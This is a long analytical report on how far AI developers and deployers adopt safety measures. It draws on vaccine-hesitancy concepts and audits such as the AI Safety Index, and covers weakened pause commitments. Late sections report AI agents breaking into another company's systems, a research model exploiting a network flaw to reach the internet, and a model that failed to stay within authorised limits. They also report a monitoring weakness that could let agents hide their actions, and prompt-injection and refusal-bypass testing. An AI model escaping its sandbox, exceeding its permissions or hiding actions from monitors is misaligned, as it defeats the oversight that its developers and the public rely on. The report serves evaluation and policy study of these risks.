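# Adoption shortfalls in AI safety measures, and what follows when controls are relaxed

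## What counts as an adoption shortfall in AI safety?

An adoption shortfall in AI safety is the gap between the safety measures available to organisations and the measures they have in place and working. This report mostly covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. Criminals use these systems for fraud and cyberattacks, and the systems also fail without anyone intending harm. Partial remedies exist for many of these problems, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe dozens of them in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. They add that effective safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, because organisations differ in whether and how they adopt them.

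Adoption shortfalls are a familiar problem in public health. Even when a vaccine works well and is available in every clinic, an epidemic can continue because too few people take it. Epidemiologists have terms for the parts of this problem and models of what happens when governments lift other restrictions too early. Applying those terms and models to AI relies on an analogy that can fail.

A safety measure is anything an organisation can put in place to reduce harm from an AI system, such as testing before release, filters against misuse, monitoring, isolating systems under test, and protecting a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work). A developer is an organisation that trains AI models. A deployer puts models, usually someone else's, into products or into its own work. One firm can be both, as when a developer sells a chatbot built on its own model. Bengio and colleagues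 use "developer" more widely, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI, but the narrower sense is more useful for questions of adoption because a firm that trains a model has options that a firm renting one lacks. For example, a developer can remove material on dangerous pathogens from the training data so that the model never learns it. A bank that buys access to the finished model cannot do that, but it can require a member of staff to approve each of the system's decisions before it takes effect.

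A missing measure is also not always a shortfall. A company that uses a model only to sort holiday photographs has little use for a filter against weapons instructions, so we can't infer its attitude to safety from the lack of one.

### Delay, refusal and lack of access

*Vaccine hesitancy* (2015) defines vaccine hesitancy as "delay in acceptance or refusal of vaccination despite availability of vaccination services". This is still the standard definition, and it came from a working group of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts (SAGE), which advises the World Health Organization on immunisation. Because the definition applies only where vaccination services are available, someone with no clinic in reach is unvaccinated but not hesitant.

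The definition carries over to organisations with little change. A developer or deployer is hesitant about a safety measure when it could adopt the measure but delays or refuses. Health researchers have extended the concept before. *Recognizing and Addressing the Contraceptive Hesitancy-Acceptability Continuum* applies it to contraception and quotes SAGE's suggestion that the approach might help with reproductive health. That was a smaller step than applying it to organisations, because individuals were still making decisions about their own bodies.

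When an organisation lacks a measure, there are four possible situations behind the gap.

Organisations may lack a safety measure because it does not exist, not because they are holding back. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall all the copies, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Nor can anyone yet prove mathematically that a large model will meet given safety conditions.

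A measure may exist but be unavailable to a particular organisation or too expensive for it. This is largely the case for protecting model weights against the most sophisticated attackers, including states. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years, and they note that AI developers have no access to the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. Similarly, a deployer that can reach a model only through the developer's online interface cannot change what the model learned in training, even if it wants to.

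The organisation may delay a measure, for example by switching on a working misuse filter some months after launch. Delay is common with vaccines too, and *Vaccine communication*, a review of how health authorities talk to the public, notes that many hesitant people do get vaccinated in the end. But delay can matter more when the product is short-lived. If a company switches on the filter nine months after launch and retires the model after twelve, three quarters of the model's use goes unfiltered, assuming a steady rate of use.

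Or the organisation may refuse. It could run the filter and decides against it, perhaps because the filter would also turn away legitimate customers.

Only delaying or refusing a measure counts as hesitancy. An organisation that cannot obtain or afford a measure lacks access to it, and a government that mistook this for reluctance would use persuasion or penalties when money or shared tools would help more.

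The vaccine literature does not consistently separate reluctance from lack of access. The SAGE Vaccine Hesitancy Working Group's *What influences vaccine acceptance* (2013) listed convenience (access) among the causes of hesitancy, alongside confidence in the vaccine and complacency about the disease. *Vaccine communication* likewise counts cost, transport and clinic hours. *A World without Measles and Rubella* reports an objection from Bedford and colleagues that people wrongly use "hesitancy" to explain all undervaccination in a population when other causes may be responsible. The objection applies at least as strongly to AI, because organisations' resources differ so much. A security programme that is a minor expense for a large developer could exceed a start-up's whole budget. A measure should therefore count as available only if the organisation in question can obtain and afford it,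 though some cases will be borderline.

Bedford and colleagues also object that hesitancy is a state of mind that influences behaviour, and that the public mistakes it for the behaviour itself. Some researchers therefore split the group. *Time preferences and COVID-19 vaccination uptake* separates refusers, who would never take a vaccine however safe or effective, from hesitant people, who would take one under certain conditions. The working group's 2013 paper, by contrast, called hesitancy a behaviour. The behavioural definition is the workable one for organisations, because outsiders rarely see a company's deliberations but can sometimes find out whether a filter is running.

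Even good data on behaviour may not reveal its cause. In *Bayesian uncertainty quantification to identify population level vaccine hesitancy behaviours*, Warne, Varghese and colleagues (2026) asked whether counts of cases, deaths and vaccinations could be used to distinguish slow uptake due to hesitancy from slow uptake due to supply and logistics. They simulated epidemics with known hesitancy, then tried to recover it from the counts. They often could not pin down the strength of any single driver, such as worry about safety, but correlations among the estimates showed that hesitancy was present and suggested which driver mattered most. This was a favourable test, with a known model and a steady stream of counts, and no such regular counts exist for AI safety measures. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have made no public commitments on the security of their weights. To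 an outsider, such a developer could be refusing to act, running late, unable to pay, or protecting its weights well without saying so.

### Coverage, efficacy and population-wide controls

Coverage is the share of a population that a measure protects. For vaccines, *Barriers, supports, and effective interventions* defines it as the proportion of the target population who have received the vaccine, and reserves "uptake" for the individual act of getting vaccinated. Epidemic modellers commonly use "uptake" to mean the proportion vaccinated as well.

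An adoption rate depends on the population it is measured against. In *Modelling the impact of vaccine hesitancy*, Olivera Mesa, Hogan and colleagues (2022) took as their ideal case a COVID-19 campaign that reached 95% of people aged 15 and over. That age group made up about 78% of the population, so the campaign covered roughly 74% of everyone. AI adoption could be measured across organisations, systems, people or use, and the choice can change the figure by much more. A published policy does not itself add to coverage, because users gain no protection from a filter that a company has announced but never switched on.

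Efficacy is the share of harm or transmission that a measure prevents where it is in place, and it always refers to a particular outcome. Olivera Mesa and colleagues modelled two vaccines, one with an efficacy of 94% against infection and 98% against hospitalisation and death, and the other with 63% and 85%.

AI measures need the same care, because "works 90% of the time" is ambiguous. Suppose a filter stops nine harmful requests in ten. Someone who tries once has a 10% chance of getting through, but someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Developers' own figures on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, count an attack as successful if it works within ten attempts. Bengio and colleagues found that this success rate has been falling across major models but remains relatively high.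 Human approval has a different limit, since people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and a reviewer who approves everything prevents very little.

Population-wide controls are limits that apply regardless of which safety measures each organisation has adopted. In an epidemic, they are non-pharmaceutical interventions, such as distancing rules and restrictions on movement, which reduce contact between people whether or not they are vaccinated. For AI, they include legal limits on releasing a model and restricted access, as when a developer offers a new model only to a small group of vetted users. They also include controls outside AI, such as those on the reagents needed for a biological attack, which apply regardless of which filters any AI company runs.

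The fit is imperfect in two ways. A developer that restricts access to its own model constrains every downstream deployer and user of that model, but it cannot restrict a rival's model, so the control does not cover the whole population. A government can also reimpose distancing rules after lifting them, but a developer cannot take back model weights it has released.

The central question is how much harm follows if governments or developers lift the population-wide controls while coverage is still low. Olivera Mesa and colleagues studied the corresponding question for COVID-19, using survey data on how many people intended to be vaccinated.

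### Ten companies and one measure

In an invented example, ten companies offer AI systems that would together cause 100 units of harm a year without any protection. A safety measure prevents 90% of the harm wherever a company adopts it. Eight companies adopt it and two refuse.

If each company has a tenth of all use, the measure covers 80% of use. If harm is proportional to use, the measure prevents 72% of the harm (0.8 coverage × 0.9 efficacy), which leaves 28 units.

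If the two refusers instead account for half of all use, the measure covers only 50% of use, even though eight out of ten companies have still adopted it. It prevents 0.5 × 0.9, or 45% of the harm, and 55 units remain, nearly twice as much as before. Coverage must therefore be weighted by use. A statement such as "most developers have adopted this" can be true but is a poor guide to how much protection the measure provides.

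In the second version, wider adoption would also help more than a better measure. If the measure prevented all harm wherever it runs, the share of harm prevented would rise from 45% to 50%. Persuading one of the refusers, with a quarter of all use, to adopt the imperfect measure would raise it to 67.5%.

Use is itself a proxy for where harm would arise. If the two refusers hosted half of ordinary use but 80% of would-be misuse, the measure would prevent only 18% of the harm from misuse.

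Suppose a population-wide control, such as a restriction on access, halves harm at all ten companies independently of the measure. Lifting it doubles harm, from 14 to 28 units if use is spread evenly, and from 27.5 to 55 if half of use is at companies that refuse the measure. Lifting the same control therefore adds more harm when coverage is low (27.5 units rather than 14), even if nothing spreads from one company to another.

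### What the comparison with vaccination needs

Bengio and colleagues compare layered AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut the risk of infection substantially though none is fully effective. Their analogy concerns several measures against one danger. It can be extended to one measure adopted unevenly across many organisations only if coverage can be measured, the measure's efficacy is known, and the harm depends on what others have adopted.

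The most practical difficulty is measuring coverage. Health services can do this by counting doses, but Bengio and colleagues find that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how consistently organisations implement their risk management practices. Weighting coverage by use also requires usage data.

The same authors describe evidence of real-world effectiveness as limited, and any measurement may be out of date within months, because developers train models to resist known attacks and attackers look for new ones. Weak evidence also affects how we should judge a refusal to adopt a measure. Turning down a filter of unknown value is a different decision from turning down a well-tested vaccine, and may be quite reasonable.

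Vaccination also protects other people, because a person who does not catch an infection does not pass it on. Precautions against some AI harms plausibly protect others too. Many applications run on a few models, so a fault that one developer leaves in place can surface in every product built on its model, whatever precautions the deployers have taken. Other harms do not spread, as when a single firm's system gives its own customers bad advice. For those, total protection is just coverage multiplied by efficacy, and there is no herd immunity threshold, the level of immunity above which an infection cannot keep spreading.

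## How far have AI developers adopted safety measures, and do they keep them?

No one routinely counts the safety measures AI developers have adopted, so most estimates come from researchers who score what the companies publish. In these audits, a few developers score well above the rest, but none has every measure in place. Several of those leaders have also weakened earlier promises.

### Promises to the White House

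In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on how much of this they had visibly done by 31 December 2024. The scores may not match the companies' practice today.

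The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator, and the researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to satisfy a promise of "advancing privacy".

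The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69% against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Two extra months can hardly explain the difference, because both groups had more than 15 months before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business. If they are right, the scores partly reflect what these companies would have done anyway. For instance, all 16 companies published information about what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models.

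The companies did worst on protecting model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so several other measures depend on this one. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, and each met two of the three indicators.

The 17% figure probably understates how well companies protect their weights. Some of the 11 companies largely do not develop models, so they have little to protect. Others may keep their security arrangements quiet because a detailed description would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

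The opposite error inflated the score for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-made images and sound, which averaged 92%. Half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and most of those companies passed automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. That is still the best result for any commitment, perhaps partly because an industry standard already existed.

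The 53% average also gives every company equal weight, so it does not show what share of AI use the measures cover.

### Grades for nine developers in 2026

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and press reports, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. They used the American scale, on which 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and 0 is an F.

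In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked more narrowly at safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. The table lists their scores alongside those from the index, including its previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

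| Company | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 questionnaire | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | No framework |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | No | 16% |
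| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | No framework |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | No | No framework |

Companies scored lowest in the 2026 index on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and might escape human control. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The graders credited the top three with substantial research but found that none had an explicit strategy.

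The index's findings on specific measures are easier to interpret than its grades. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. In such a trial, researchers compare how much harm people could do with access to a model and how much others could do without it. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of the model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

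Seven of the eight companies that appear in both editions scored lower in 2026, and only Meta improved. The declines at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too small to mean much, especially since the institute also changed its method. It added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and brought in a new grader. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek roughly halved, which is harder to explain by these changes.

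The Future of Life Institute still listed the Summer 2026 edition on its website at the start of December 2026. The latest grades therefore do not cover anything developers did after early June.

### What the safety frameworks contain

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve companies had done so and that six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had made the same promise but not kept it. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, also counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

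Publishing a framework requires little of a company, so Stelling and colleagues also scored what the twelve documents commit each company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8%. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

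Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that matching nuclear power is an aspirational standard for a young industry. They therefore calculated the score a company would get by copying, for each criterion, the best provision that any of the twelve had already published. That score was 54%, three times the median.

This comparison helps to separate reluctance from lack of access, because competitors have already published the provisions and most of these companies should be able to afford to copy them. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The best published provisions would earn 75% in this area, while the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks had nothing on internal audit. Appointing auditors and writing down who can stop a release should cost a large developer far less than defending its model weights against a foreign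 state, so lack of money is a poor explanation for this part of the shortfall.

Other gaps may reflect a lack of knowledge. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and nearly all scored zero on looking for kinds of danger not yet identified. Methods for measuring some of these risks are still being developed.

### What such audits can show

All three audits measure disclosure more than practice, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a careless one with a detailed policy may score well. As an example of the second case, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, and it did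 not try to assess spending on securing model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. The institute's graders, who also considered research and test results, placed Google DeepMind far ahead. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that statement as bad policy and still apply every available safeguard to its own models.

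The four companies that did not answer the institute's questionnaire averaged 0.58, and the five that answered averaged 1.83. Part of this gap could come from the method, because the questionnaire let companies supply unpublished evidence and answering it was itself an indicator. But companies with little to report may also be less willing to answer, so the low scores of non-respondents are some evidence of weak practice. xAI's score fell in the first edition for which it returned no answers, and graders also criticised the company over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children.

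Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. AFP explained that Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. The objection has some force, since one indicator concerns protections that stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a developer can't enforce these once people have downloaded the weights. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework, and Mistral had promised a safety framework in Seoul.

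The Chinese developers are hard to assess for a different reason, which is that they answer to state rules more than to voluntary promises. The institute gave its graders a summary of China's laws and technical standards so that they wouldn't judge these companies by Western habits of self-regulation. The graders still attributed the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to their regulatory environment, and described complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" on existential risk. That may be a fair criticism of the companies' initiative, but it matters less for coverage, because a filter required by law protects users just as well as one a company chose to install. Whether Chinese rules require measures against the most severe risks is a harder question, and it can't be determined from a grade for voluntary effort.

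Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing the models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that applies common tricks for getting around refusals. The result does not depend on what a developer publishes. However, such tests cover only what a user can observe, so they cannot assess weight security or internal monitoring.

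### Weaker promises to pause

The most demanding promise in the early safety frameworks was to stop if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or abandoned that promise.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, those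 with the weakest protections would set the pace.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

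Google DeepMind said in its first framework, in May 2024, that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put release or development on hold or take other precautions. In the February 2025 version, the company said that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because the measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations applied them. The institute's graders concluded that the company had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments.

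In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of risk the company could not reduce. The graders found that Meta had since retreated from its pause commitments too. They also criticised the framework for not disclosing thresholds and for giving the board no power over release decisions.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. When a company publishes no log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. In one case the researchers describe, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and xAI left them out of the final framework it published in August.

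Safety promises are more fragile when they depend on what competitors do. Suppose ten developers each promise to run a safeguard, but each promise lapses as soon as any competitor goes without it. One defection then releases the other nine, who would have remained bound if their promises had been unconditional. OpenAI's clause has conditions that make it narrower than this, but the graders saw the same weakness across the industry and warned that it encourages a race to the bottom.

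The companies' position has some merit. Safeguards at one developer do less good if users can get the same help from a competitor, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little. But this argument holds only if the competitor's model is just as capable and just as easy to misuse. Otherwise, the safeguard still prevents harm.

The companies have set similar conditions for an industry-wide slowdown. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each statement was conditional on several developers, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms others could verify. None of the companies committed to stopping first. The institute also records that between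 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use of their models.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the graders, went further, writing on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now planned to release new systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes beyond the revised policies, which permit a company to continue but do not commit it to doing so. It was still unclear what the companies would do, and OpenAI soon faced that choice.

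### Pauses and restrictions from August 2026

OpenAI tightened several controls after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In August it announced a pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. At the same time, it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that new monitoring added about 20% to computing overhead. OpenAI accepted this substantial increase while competitors were still releasing models.

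On 1 September OpenAI rated its new model, Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said Astra required stronger safeguards but did not treat the rating as a reason to withhold it altogether. The 2023 limits would not necessarily have required OpenAI to withhold it either, since they applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, not to a model's raw capability.

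A broader pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. A research model still in training had exploited an error in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to move between systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The training environments no longer have access to the live internet.

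OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is better evidence of restraint than a policy document, because the company gave up a planned product.

By November OpenAI had turned some of these emergency steps into standing procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, describes a safety review before each stage of a model's development and use. The company also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to IT之家, OpenAI acknowledges that this work slows its releases. OpenAI has also built a control system that can halt a model's output in research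 work within 35 seconds of an order. The system works at the level of the computers that run the models, so research teams do not have to build their own.

OpenAI has continued to release powerful models under restrictions. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers in one programme access to GPT-6 Cyber, a "Critical"-rated model built to find and exploit security flaws, and planned to extend access to all the programme's approved customers within weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Withholding such a model entirely would therefore also deprive defenders of a way to find such flaws. The restriction protects the public only as long as the vetting works and nobody steals the weights.

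These measures show that a developer with a competitor clause in its policy may still stop when it sees a danger in its own systems, but they do not restore the older kind of promise. OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when its repairs were good enough to resume, and the September halt lasted only 11 days. A dangerous model that took a year to make safe would be a much harder test, particularly if a competitor were about to release something similar.

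Outside checks on the repairs have only begun. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules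 for publishing the results. If the assessors can publish freely, outsiders will be able to compare OpenAI's practice with its promises without relying mainly on the company's own account.

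## How far have companies that deploy AI adopted safety measures?

Most deployers buy access to a developer's model or download an open one. The developer's safeguards may not carry over into what a deployer builds, but the deployer can add its own. No audit covers all deployers, so the evidence comes from studies of particular groups, and much of it concerns what companies publish.

### Thirty AI agents

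An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little human involvement, for example by browsing websites, editing files or updating customer records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat products such as ChatGPT Agent, five worked mainly through a web browser, and thirteen were platforms that businesses use to automate their work. Model developers made some of the agents, and most of the rest ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

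The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them about safety. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. For nine agents they found no documented guardrails, such as limits on which tools the agent can use or defences against prompt injection. Only nine had documented sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed-off environment to limit the damage from its mistakes. Four agents that could act on their own had no documented way to stop them.

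Ordinary security measures were more common. Eighteen agents had a programme for outsiders to report security flaws, and all but five documented compliance with a recognised standard, such as one for information security. Business customers often ask for these standards, but the standards existed before AI agents did, and complying with them does not rule out mistakes such as an agent deleting the wrong records.

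Tests of the underlying model do not settle that question either. A chatbot that misunderstands a request gives a bad answer, but an agent with access to a customer database can act on the misunderstanding. The researchers found safety reports on the agent itself, rather than its model, for only four of the 30 agents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

These figures, like those in the audits of developers, depend on what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they found no public information and kept "None" for confirmed absence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. A company with good test results had some reason to send them, although it may have ignored the email.

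### Guardrails left to the customer

Many of the business platforms, such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, let customers build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues found that guardrails on these platforms were generally optional modules, and they found little information on any built-in protection. Coverage depends on how many customers switch the guardrails on, and the researchers had no data on that.

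In HubSpot's Breeze, a sales and marketing platform, for example, responsibility is divided among OpenAI, which supplies the model; HubSpot, which supplies templates and safeguards around the model; and the customer, who fills in the templates and decides which actions need a person's approval. HubSpot requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can run without it. Customers make these choices without being able to inspect how the model works, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use the platform.

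Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single organisation in such chains bears clear responsibility. The developer may expect the platform to restrict the agent's actions, the platform may expect the customer to do it, and the customer may believe that a product from a well-known company is already safe.

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who build on other organisations' models. Eight relied on the suppliers to follow safety practices, often because they trusted a company's reputation. That trust may be justified for the model, but the supplier has not tested the finished product.

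Leaving choices to customers is sometimes sensible, because a hospital and a clothing shop need different limits. Breeze agents also work mostly inside the customer's own databases, which restricts the harm they can do to others. The danger is greater when an agent can send messages, spend money or act on outside websites.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond technology products to large companies in every sector. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Of these 200 companies, 186 deployed AI in their products or their own operations, and only 15 developed general-purpose models.

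The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model picked out relevant passages, and a human reviewer decided whether each company had acknowledged each of 24 risks, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

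Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. That estimate counts each of the 100 randomly drawn smaller companies as nine, which implies that about 65 of them acknowledged none.

Lack of AI use explains little of this silence, because 90 of those 100 smaller companies deployed AI. Use is also growing quickly. Saeri and colleagues cite US Census Bureau figures showing that 42% of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI by August 2026, up from 33% in January.

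Some of the 24 risks have little to do with most businesses. For example, a supermarket has little reason to write about a race between AI developers, and none of the top 100 companies mentioned one. The researchers therefore also compared the companies' documents with 272 experts' judgements of which sectors are vulnerable to which risks. When the experts rated a sector "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, the top 100 companies in that sector still failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

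Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one mitigation, meaning an action to reduce risk from AI. Only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging any risk. The researchers had planned to match each mitigation to a risk but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail. The 71% figure is a poor indicator of coverage because it counts a company with one mitigation on one product the same as a company with a full safety programme.

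The study probably understates what companies do in private, as its authors accept. They invited 173 companies to correct the record, and 16 replied. But these companies have less reason for secrecy than developers protecting their model weights, because a company can acknowledge that its AI systems might have security flaws without revealing its defences.

Companies may also choose which risks to mention with investors in mind. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an earlier study of American companies' annual filings summarised in *Unmitigated?*, found that more companies were disclosing AI risks but that they wrote mainly about legal and competitive concerns. A company can leave harm to the public out of its filing even when it knows about that harm.

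### What people who build AI software report

Company documents show little about daily work, so Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 people who build software on pre-trained models, which someone else has already trained. Between 78% and 97% of respondents rated each of eight safety concerns as very or extremely important. The highest figure was for problems in the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job.

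Respondents also rated how often they followed eight safety practices, on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical priority). The averages ranged from 2.86 to 3.25. Data quality scored highest, while collecting users' feedback on safety and keeping clear documentation scored lowest. About 13% of respondents never collected safety feedback from users.

Adoption looked more uneven in the interviews. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing their models for safety. Seven filtered their models' inputs or outputs, and seven monitored their models after release. Only five described studying safety information about a model before using it, and three described examining the data behind it. Others may have done these things without mentioning them. Early checks matter because a team can still choose a different model at that stage.

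The amount of work that counted as "testing" also varied widely, even between teams that would both answer "yes" if a survey asked whether they tested for safety. One interviewee's team put a few randomly selected questions to the model and looked at the answers. Another used automatic scoring to pick out weak responses for people to review.

To compare these concerns with reported failures, the researchers classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. About 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, including people relying too heavily on a system's output. Survey respondents had given this concern the lowest importance score of the eight, although 81% rated it highly. The percentages suggest that developers underrate what happens after their software reaches users, but they don't show how common each failure is, because the database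 depends on what the public notices and submits.

### Marks on AI-generated images

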